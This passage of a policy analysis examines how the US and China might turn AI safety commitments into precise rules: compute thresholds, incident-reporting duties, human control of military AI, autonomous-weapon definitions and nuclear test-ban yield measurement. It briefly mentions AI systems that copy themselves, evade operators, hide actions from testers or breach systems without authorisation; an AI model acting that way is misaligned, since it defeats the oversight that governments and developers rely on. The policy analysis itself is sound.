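| Frontier risk framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release | Cyberattack, biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Voluntary |
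| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | The Act is law, and the code is a voluntary way to comply |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | A classified process that designates "covered frontier models" | Chiefly cyberattack | Voluntary |

GCSP adds that South Korea's AI law also uses about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact, and that a bipartisan bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. It concludes that a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations could serve as an international reference point.

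The American order and the Shanghai framework do not select systems by computing figure. The documents that do agree on a figure use it to mark which systems deserve attention, and developers may exceed it if they accept the duties that come with it. The MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, forbids training above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, which is four times what the draft would allow but a twenty-fifth of the 10²⁶ that would bring it to regulators' attention. Governments that accept 10²⁶ as a trigger for those duties have not accepted 10²⁴ as a ceiling.

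The trigger can still become a narrow specification. Let θ be the agreed threshold and C(m) the operations that went into model m. The rule would be:

for every model m with C(m) ≥ θ, and every release of m, a tester on an agreed list signed a report on m before that release.

A rule against releasing a model without a test report is a safety property, since a release without a report is a single visible event. It passes the neutrality test because nobody has to judge what the model says. It is also far closer to published policy than a ceiling is. GCSP calls testing before release "the strongest point of agreement" among governments. However, the rule doesn't require the model to pass, so a developer could release a model even if the report found that it helps people make nerve gas. Requiring the model to pass would make the rule more useful, but the parties would then have to agree on the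 test.

Even on testing, the positions agree less than they appear to. GCSP treats the American order as a template for such testing, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order doesn't directly mention testing. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but the only stated purpose is to identify which models the order covers, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

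Loss of control is more prominent in Chinese leaders' statements than in current American policy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI compiled such statements to show that China wants to coordinate, so they are a favourable selection. At a Shanghai conference a year earlier, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo warned that AI that improves itself could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Washington's order is mainly about hackers. The two governments therefore share a concern about misuse by outsiders more clearly than they share the concern behind the replication rule, which is about the AI systems themselves.

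### Studies that measured the overlap

Matching quotations are easy to find in documents from two large countries, so it matters how researchers choose and read the documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) takes a more systematic approach. Researchers fluent in both languages read more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents in the original and coded which risks and governance methods each one covered. The concerns they found on both sides included the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems.

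These are broad qualities, and neither is one of the three narrow candidates. Defining "reliable" would require all the steps that made "human approval" so troublesome. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for topics that diplomats could usefully discuss, and such topics can be hard to turn into a formula. The number of documents that mention a quality also doesn't show how much a government would give up for it.

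*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how joint safety research might backfire. Such research could speed up dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software. The paper assesses four areas of research against these risks and finds that two of them, shared protocols and mechanisms for verifying claims about AI, look particularly suitable.

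Both matter to an agreement based on proofs, which would first need a proof checker and a common file format. The result for weapons knowledge is less encouraging, because tests of whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments keep secret for good reason. Bucknall and colleagues warn that this information could leak to the other side. Two states could therefore both want to keep such knowledge from terrorists but be unwilling to show each other their test questions. Cooperation on preventing replication looks easier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that one state could share a technique that stops AI systems from copying themselves if the technique reveals nothing sensitive, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons in the early 1960s.

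This is a reasoned assessment by 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation, so it is better evidence of what Western experts would consider safe to share than of what Chinese experts would. Chinese researchers take part in similar work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities, lists participants from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei.

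Opinion surveys could show whether support for these rules extends beyond specialists, but a search found no sound survey that asked experts or the public in both the United States and China about them. The closest substitute is the consultation before the UN's Geneva meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first. People who write to the UN aren't a representative sample, but the governments' answer is informative because governments would have to sign any agreement.

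### Rules about speech

The scientists' lists contain no rule about political speech, which is probably one reason people from both countries could sign them. Both governments have such rules, though. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. An American executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

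If a user asks what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a model that changes the subject would satisfy a Chinese censor but fail the American requirement to seek the truth. Describing the killings would meet the American requirement but not satisfy the censor, so no single specification for political answers could satisfy both. Better translation wouldn't remove the difference, because each government calls its own requirement neutral or responsible.

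The two rules can coexist as long as neither goes into the shared text. China's applies to services for the public in China and the American one to federal purchases, so a company can sell different models in each market. Clauses that look like safety rules but depend on judging speech would cause trouble, most likely a clause on manipulation. Manipulation is on the Global Call's list and in the EU code, and GCSP includes it among four risks that "nobody disputes". Most governments would sign a sentence against mass manipulation, but one could then apply it to foreign election propaganda and another to foreign reporting on its dissidents.

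Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that China's first AI regulations aimed to protect its existing controls on information. Regulators later used the same tools, such as compulsory registration and testing of models, for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. If China applied an agreed weapons rule through this system, its inspectors might well check for banned political content as well as banned chemistry in the same visit, which would give an American company reason to object even if the shared rule was flawless.

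### The case against a shared red line

Some American writers oppose any treaty. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that nobody can say what "safe" or "aligned" means across countries when people disagree about it within them. They add that a limit on what AI systems can do might also limit speech that the US Constitution protects, that checking compliance would require access to models and data that companies won't give, and that authoritarian states would cheat. They conclude that the United States should keep talking but accept no binding constraints.

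Their first argument works well against agreements full of general principles, which were their main target, but much less well against a count of operations. McBride and Thierer contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where there was "a clear and well-defined goal" and the components were scarce enough to monitor. A narrow specification is an attempt to supply such a goal. The objection about access is harder to answer, because a proof certificate is of little use to a state that can't examine the program it covers. They also doubt that AI will lead to new threats from weapons of mass destruction. They wrote in January 2025, before the UK AI Security Institute published its results on virus procedures, but their doubt shows that GCSP's "nobody disputes" is an exaggeration.

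Chinese writers have a different suspicion, that the language of AI safety is used to shut competitors out. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University accepts that advanced models pose real dangers in cyberspace, biology and chemistry, but objects that American institutions write most of the standards, American companies build the models, and terms such as "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". Dong proposes verification that doesn't depend on trust, including tamper-evident records and, for code that a model writes, mathematical proof. Even then, Dong expects the placement of red lines to "remain contentious", and wants continuous checks because a one-off certificate would soon be out of date.

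Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, argued in September 2026 for a looser arrangement than a fixed red line, which specifies what must never happen. He prefers shared terms for risks and agreed levels of response that specify what the parties do as a danger grows.

Liu's preference would remove the need to agree on a single forbidden act, and parts of it could still become formulas. GCSP suggests that developers report serious incidents within about 72 hours. "No incident at level 3 goes unreported for more than 72 hours" is a safety property because it sets a deadline, as the thirty-day rule did for accident reporting. Someone would still have to decide which incidents belong at level 3. A program can assign the level if it depends on measurable facts, such as whether model weights left a listed machine. If it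 depends on how serious the incident seems, each side will rate its own accidents as less serious than they are.

Sheehan would postpone all shared rules because he thinks enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers of its own AI systems for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers would still meet to exchange warnings and testing methods, including tests for whether a model can evade its operator. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He would also keep safety out of any bargain over chip exports, because a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

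The plan is realistic about both governments and needs no shared specification, world model or certificate, but without these it offers no protection against a rival who decides that safety is too burdensome. Sheehan replies that experts who talk at length can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. That is plausible, but such talks reveal little about what a government will do under pressure. He concedes that the approach may not be enough. It might still help prepare for formal rules if the two sides' testers came to use the same measurements, but it would help little if each side kept its own.

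### One statement in two languages

Even an agreed text may differ in meaning between its language versions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and appears in both the Chinese name of the safety dialogues and the phrase for national security. For a Chinese official, a promise of "AI *anquan*" can include the political stability that the content rules protect, which an American negotiator who hears "AI safety" may not realise.

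The London statement shows how easily meanings drift in translation, even when everyone is cooperating. The English version refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This discrepancy has no practical consequences, but a similar tenfold error in a compute limit would change which models are legal.

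The main recommendation also differs between the English and Chinese versions. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts". In Chinese, they should commit to working together to prevent the threats. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English summary from another Tsinghua institute, uses the phrase "coordinated prevention efforts". A government that only strengthened its own power grid would satisfy the English sentence, but perhaps not the Chinese one.

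## What rival governments have agreed in talks so far

Two sets of negotiations show what wording officials from rival governments will accept. The United States and China have held talks about AI since 2024, and each government publishes its own account of them. A larger group of states in Geneva, including the United States, China and Russia, has spent more than a decade negotiating a text on weapons that choose their own targets. As far as the public record shows, neither set of talks has dealt with mathematical proofs. Engineers could still try to turn the agreed phrases into formulas, but they could not finish wherever the governments had left something undecided.

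### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and six months later their officials met in Geneva. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, calls the outcomes "modest".

The mismatch between the two delegations was part of the trouble. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator played only supporting roles. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*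 suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Diplomats can agree that a danger is serious, but they would need engineers to help settle which computing jobs belong to a training run.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counts more than two years without an official dialogue. Such a gap would harm a shared formula more than a statement of goodwill. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a limit that nobody revises for two years ends up nine times too loose.

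In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in Asia Society's words. Asia Society, writing before the talks of autumn 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

A first attempt at a formula is easy:

for every launch e of a nuclear weapon, there is an order that names e, and an authorised human signed it before e.

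This safety property passes the neutrality test, but it requires only a signature, which falls short of the control the presidents spoke of. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports two hundred incoming missiles and recommends a strike, and the president has six minutes to decide and no other information. If he signs, the formula holds, even though he has done little more than accept the machine's conclusion.

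Negotiators could also require that the person first see data from a sensor that the AI system doesn't process, and have a minimum time to consider it. Armed forces that fear losing their missiles on the ground would probably refuse the minimum time. Neither government would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, so neither could check a certificate about it. The Lima understanding was probably easy to reach because both governments already meant to leave the decision to humans and neither had to show the other anything.

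### The dialogue with two names

Talks resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed there to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. The first session took place in September under the mechanism that handles tariffs, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Reuters' sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. Using the tariff mechanism conflicts with Sheehan's view that AI safety should be kept out of any bargain over chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the session to work on basic terms "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks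 in September*). Neither government announced a definition.

Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the fullest pair of texts so far, a White House fact sheet and a Chinese list of outcomes. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the fact sheet and remarks by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives China's list. Comments from China's foreign ministry appear in *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (Xinhua, 2026) and *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (Yeni Şafak).

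| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | By November 2026 | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
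| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects their choice of the term" |
| Global governance | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The United Nations should have a central role |

The first four rows are so alike that the two sides must have worked from a common draft. Even in those rows, a session in October would have met the terms of the American sentence but not the Chinese one. The two sides disagree in the last two rows, and they kept those disagreements out of the common part by each stating its own view separately.

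Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied this, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. For most purposes this is a quarrel about branding, because American officials use the two terms for the same thing.

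The difference could matter in a formula. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, and many would say that no existing system qualifies. On that reading, the American text covers no incidents today, while the Chinese text covers every kind of AI. An American official could ignore the escape of an ordinary AI agent and still comply. The remedy is a single definition that both language versions cite, such as "any program whose behaviour results from training on data". The governments could then keep using whichever name they liked.

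Trump and Xi also described their countries' shared aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said at the White House that both countries had the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". He may have meant that people must approve what systems do, or that they must be able to shut them down. Either would require some change, unless he thought developers already do enough.

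### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, and the easiest to imagine writing as a formula. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That criterion fails the neutrality test because each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

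Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, after the summit had different events in mind. Triolo's likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected both governments to concentrate on events that do serious physical or economic damage. His example was an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. None of them was drafting a definition, but reading their remarks as definitions shows how far apart reasonable choices are:

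| Event | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a test, an American agent reads files on a Chinese ministry's server and damages nothing | Report | No report | Report |
| In a Shanghai laboratory, a model with no internet connection hides its actions from its testers | No report | No report | Report |
| A software fault in a hospital's AI scheduling system closes the hospital for a week | No report | Report | No report |

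A duty to report needs such precision if either side is to accuse the other of staying silent, whereas an official using a channel for talking can simply call when unsure. Triolo's trigger is the closest to a formula, because access logs and lists of permissions can show whether an agent entered a system without authorisation. But because it covers only "either country", it would miss some events that both governments care about, such as one VOA mentions in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there.

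Let I be the agreed set of incidents, d(e) the moment when someone in the responsible country detects incident e, and h the number of hours allowed. The duty could be:

for every e in I, a message describing e reaches the other government no later than d(e) + h.

Like the 72-hour reporting rule, this is a safety property. Its weak point is that the clock starts at detection, d(e), so a company that doesn't monitor its agents detects nothing and owes no report. Starting the clock when the incident happens would close that gap, but then a careful government could break the rule without knowing about the incident. The parties could combine a clock that starts at detection with a separate duty to keep certain logs and examine them every day, since a program can check compliance with that duty. Triolo similarly says that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the main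 AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other.

Any such rule would work poorly for deliberate attacks, because a government that orders one won't report itself. The victim could still use an incident channel to ask whether an attack was an accident, and Sisson would want contact to reach the leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems. But the answer would be a statement by the other government, which a proof checker can't verify.

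### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions, but nothing about this appeared in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The wording therefore comes from an interview, and Bessent worded the understanding three ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records:

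- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The Chinese account has no matching line about military decisions. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent "security risks associated with AI" and ensure that it "remains under human control". Beijing may well accept Bessent's description, but its published commitment is broader and vaguer.

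Bessent's versions are also different rules. They give different verdicts on three simple cases:

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Autonomous for major military actions" | "Launched without a human being involved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system reroutes fuel lorries, and no person sees the order | Breach | Complies, because this is not major | Complies, because this is not major |
| A soldier activates a drone, which finds and destroys one lorry hours later | Depends on whether activating the drone counts as involvement | Complies, unless one strike is major | Complies |
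| A general signs a plan for an offensive, and an AI system then picks 500 targets over a week | Breach, if each target is a separate decision | Depends on whether the offensive or each strike is the "action" | Complies |

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither "major military actions" nor the level of human participation is defined. "Major" could be defined by a threshold, such as the quantity of explosive, the number of targets or the rank of the officer who must normally authorize the action. Rank might be the easiest to agree on because armies already have rules about who can authorize what, but the two armies' rules differ and each keeps its own secret.

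"Involved" is harder to define because it is ambiguous, like "human approval" in the rule about copies. A person might approve each strike or only the overall plan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If a rule only counted signatures, an officer who accepted a recommendation every ten seconds would be involved in every strike. To rule this out, negotiators would have to set a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per officer per hour. They would then be bargaining over how fast each army may fight, and Liao says China's forces want to use AI to act faster than their opponents.

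At a press conference on 20 November, Trump also announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, the two had joined Vladimir Putin in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". All three were mostly silent about AI, according to *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The separate AI dialogue seems to have opened. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, links to an 11 November story about its launch, but a search found no agreed text from the dialogue.

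Udinmwen's article of 28 November is the latest report that the search found on the Shenzhen understanding. The two presidents were next due to meet at the G20 summit, which the United States hosts in December. The summit was an unpromising place to seek firmer wording because, according to Stan, Washington had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Drafting a definition of an autonomous weapon

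Talks on autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have made more progress on definitions. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report setting out "elements for an instrument", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The experts left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

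Some states recorded reservations when they accepted the report. Diplomats can accept this kind of consensus because everyone knows which sentences each state doubts. But a formal specification can't include doubts, so each reservation would have to become an exception that all the parties accept. Otherwise each state would need its own version of the specification, and a certificate valid under one version might be invalid under another.

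#### Identify, select, engage

The experts' draft characterises an autonomous weapon as one that may identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Identifying a target means recognising that an object is, say, a radar station. Selecting means choosing which one to attack, and engaging means attacking it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes systems that "select and engage" targets, but does not mention identifying them.

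The difference is larger than it looks. Each task can fall to a person or to the machine, which makes eight combinations. Three ways of joining the verbs cover different numbers of them:

| The machine must | Combinations covered | Analysts list all the targets, and the weapon picks one and attacks | The weapon finds targets, a person picks one, and the weapon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, select and engage | 1 of 8 | Not covered | Not covered |
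| Select and engage | 2 of 8 | Covered | Not covered |
| Identify or select, and also engage | 3 of 8 | Covered | Covered |

Adding "identify" to a list joined by "and" narrows the definition, even though it makes the text look more thorough. A weapon must do everything on the list to be covered, so a state could keep one outside the rules by having analysts load a list of targets before launch. The last version, by contrast, would cover even a weapon that waits for a person to choose every target.

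A program could apply any of the three versions, because each combines yes-or-no facts, but it would need definitions that settle those facts. A News notes that autonomous weapons work from "predefined target characteristics", which people write. If a person describes a kind of tank and the weapon attacks every vehicle that matches, one side could claim that the person identified the target and the other that the machine did. The parties would have to define identification by a visible event, such as a person marking that particular object on an image less than an hour before the attack.

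In 2018 China proposed a much narrower scope for the talks. It listed five features of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Engineers could write this feature as a formula fairly easily, but a manufacturer could avoid a rule based on it by fitting an off switch. Such a rule would restrict as little as the one about "systems registered as autonomous".

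#### The word "lethal"

The experts' mandate concerns "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, and delegations have argued over whether the word belongs in the definition. Human Rights Watch leaves it out and refers to systems that select and engage targets. Including the word makes the definition depend on a weapon's effects, which vary with who is near the target and how commanders use the weapon. The same drone may kill a crew one day and destroy an empty lorry the next. The law of war also protects civilians from injury and damage to their property.

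A weapon's own records show when it selects and engages a target. A specification that covers lethality would need a world model that includes the people around the target, and the two sides of a war would disagree about those people more than about anything else. If delegations want to keep the word "lethal" for political reasons, they could define it by the weapon's design, for instance by listing the types of warhead it includes.

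#### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" resembles the American position, since a Pentagon directive has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners prefer "control", and the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Including both words probably helped delegations accept the text, and "context-appropriate" lets each armed force decide how much judgement or control a situation needs.

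As it stands, nobody could prove that a weapon complies with this phrase. "Context-appropriate" implies a table with contexts on one side and the required controls on the other, and the delegations have not written the table. They could replace judgement with limits that a person sets in advance:

for every attack x by weapon w, there is an authorisation, signed by a human before x, whose area, time, target types and maximum number of attacks include x.

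Suppose an officer authorises a weapon to attack warships in one ten-kilometre square of open sea, at most four times in six hours. The weapon attacks in the first, fifth and seventh hours. The log records the third attack, which is a breach because it came after the six hours ended. A program could stop the weapon from firing outside the limits, and engineers could prove that it does, much as they would prove that an operation counter never passes its maximum. The table of contexts could then set a smaller area and a shorter time for a city than for the open sea.

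The formula still depends on the weapon identifying its target correctly. If the software labels a hospital ship as a warship, the attack falls within the authorisation and the certificate remains valid. Parties to a war must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments. No formula of this kind covers that duty, so a commander would have to fulfil it when choosing the limits, and courts would judge afterwards whether he did.

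### The November conference on autonomous weapons

The convention's states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. By midweek 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

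The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference settled on "develop", though Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate". Both words probably translate the French *élaborer*. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

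A resolution can pass with 163 votes over the objections of the few states that build the most advanced weapons. Under the convention's consensus practice, which Human Rights Watch blames for years of stalemate, any of those states can block a text. The consensus text is therefore better evidence of what rivals might agree to, because states that oppose binding rules let it through. They accepted a description of the weapons and a list of elements, but objected to wording that would have started a negotiation over obligations.

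This suggests that work on formal specifications could begin before work on a treaty. Governments that won't yet promise anything may still help define what they might later make promises about, and a definition that engineers can apply would be useful however the legal question is settled. The objection is that states accept definitions easily because nothing depends on them yet. Once a definition determined whose weapons were illegal, the delegations would probably reopen the argument over its wording.

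### The candidate rules in the talks

The governments have not agreed to any of the three candidate rules. The phrases they have agreed on concern who makes a decision, and the one closest to a candidate rule, human control, has the same defects as "human approval" in the replication rule. Bessent has said that future sessions could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. Like the agreement Liu Chong prefers, these protocols would set out how to respond and would not prohibit anything.

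Computing power has come up only as something the two sides compete over. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". A compute limit needs a complete list of each side's chips, and China has little reason to give Washington such a list while Washington is trying to reduce the number of chips China can use. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks that the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would suspect the same of any limit that kept the present order in place.

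The talks also leave out verification, the hardest part of the problem. Nothing agreed so far requires either government to let its rival check anything, so we can't tell from the public record whether either would accept a rule that came with inspections, a shared list of chips or a program the other side could read. Officials may have discussed such things privately. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

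The two governments can write precise clauses together when they want to. In the Chinese list from September, item 5, on trade, specifies a reciprocal tariff reduction of 30 billion dollars, while item 7, on AI, contains no figures except the date of the next meeting.

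## Arms-control limits that rivals had to measure in the same way

Hostile governments have also written exact figures into weapons treaties. In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments accepted the limit, but they argued for more than a decade about how to estimate a test's yield from the shaking of the ground.

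### Choosing 150 kilotons

The delegations left the yield limit to their leaders. One delegate, writing in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), had expected between 100 and 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Nixon's arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these three limits.

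The highest figure probably won because it restricted the American weapons programme least. It also removed an inequality, since large blasts in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an Arctic island where it is thought to have tested up to 3,000 kilotons. The treaty did not take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit. Each side assumed that the other had collected the data it needed. A compute limit that took effect two years after signature would encourage the same rush.

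### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists average the strength of an explosion's waves at many stations into a magnitude, m, and convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions in Nevada, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of a test's seismic waves than the rock under the Soviet sites does, so a Soviet test registers a higher magnitude than an American test of the same size. American scientists had a warning of this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula for estimating yield from magnitude gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. The error can be corrected by subtracting an amount called the bias from the magnitude before applying the formula, but the size of the bias was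 disputed.

Take a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, a level that the largest tests reached in the years after 1976. Without a correction, 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, and 10^2.80 is about 630 kilotons. Other choices give very different answers:

| Method | Estimated yield for magnitude 6.2 | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 631 kt | 4.2 |
| Bias of 0.2, the American government's choice in 1977 | 355 kt | 2.4 |
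| Bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for the test site in Kazakhstan | 173 kt | 1.2 |
| Formula fitted later to the Kazakhstan site itself | about 150 kt | 1.0 |

The last row uses a formula from Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*.

According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that a correction was needed but recommended about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. People who believed the accusations and people who doubted them were interpreting the same seismograms. Those who believed that Moscow was cheating put its largest tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, while Sykes and his colleague Ines Cifuentes put them close to 150, according to the University of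 Alaska's Geophysical Institute.

The best evidence for the larger correction came from methods that didn't depend on it. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, lose little strength in hot rock and have their own formula for yield. Evernden and Marsh found that the two formulas agreed for the Kazakhstan site if the bias was about 0.45. Wave travel times gave the same value. States that dispute a conversion need a second measurement with different sources of error. For a compute limit, inspectors might compare a data centre's operation counters with its electricity use.

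Even with the right bias, individual readings scatter. Analysts credited the American method of 1974 with "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that for a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of readings would fall between 75 and 300. A state that tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would therefore appear to exceed it half the time. The parties also need a rule for which readings count as violations. They could, for example, count only those above the limit multiplied by the uncertainty factor, which would be 300 kilotons for a factor of 2 and 195 for a factor of 1.3.

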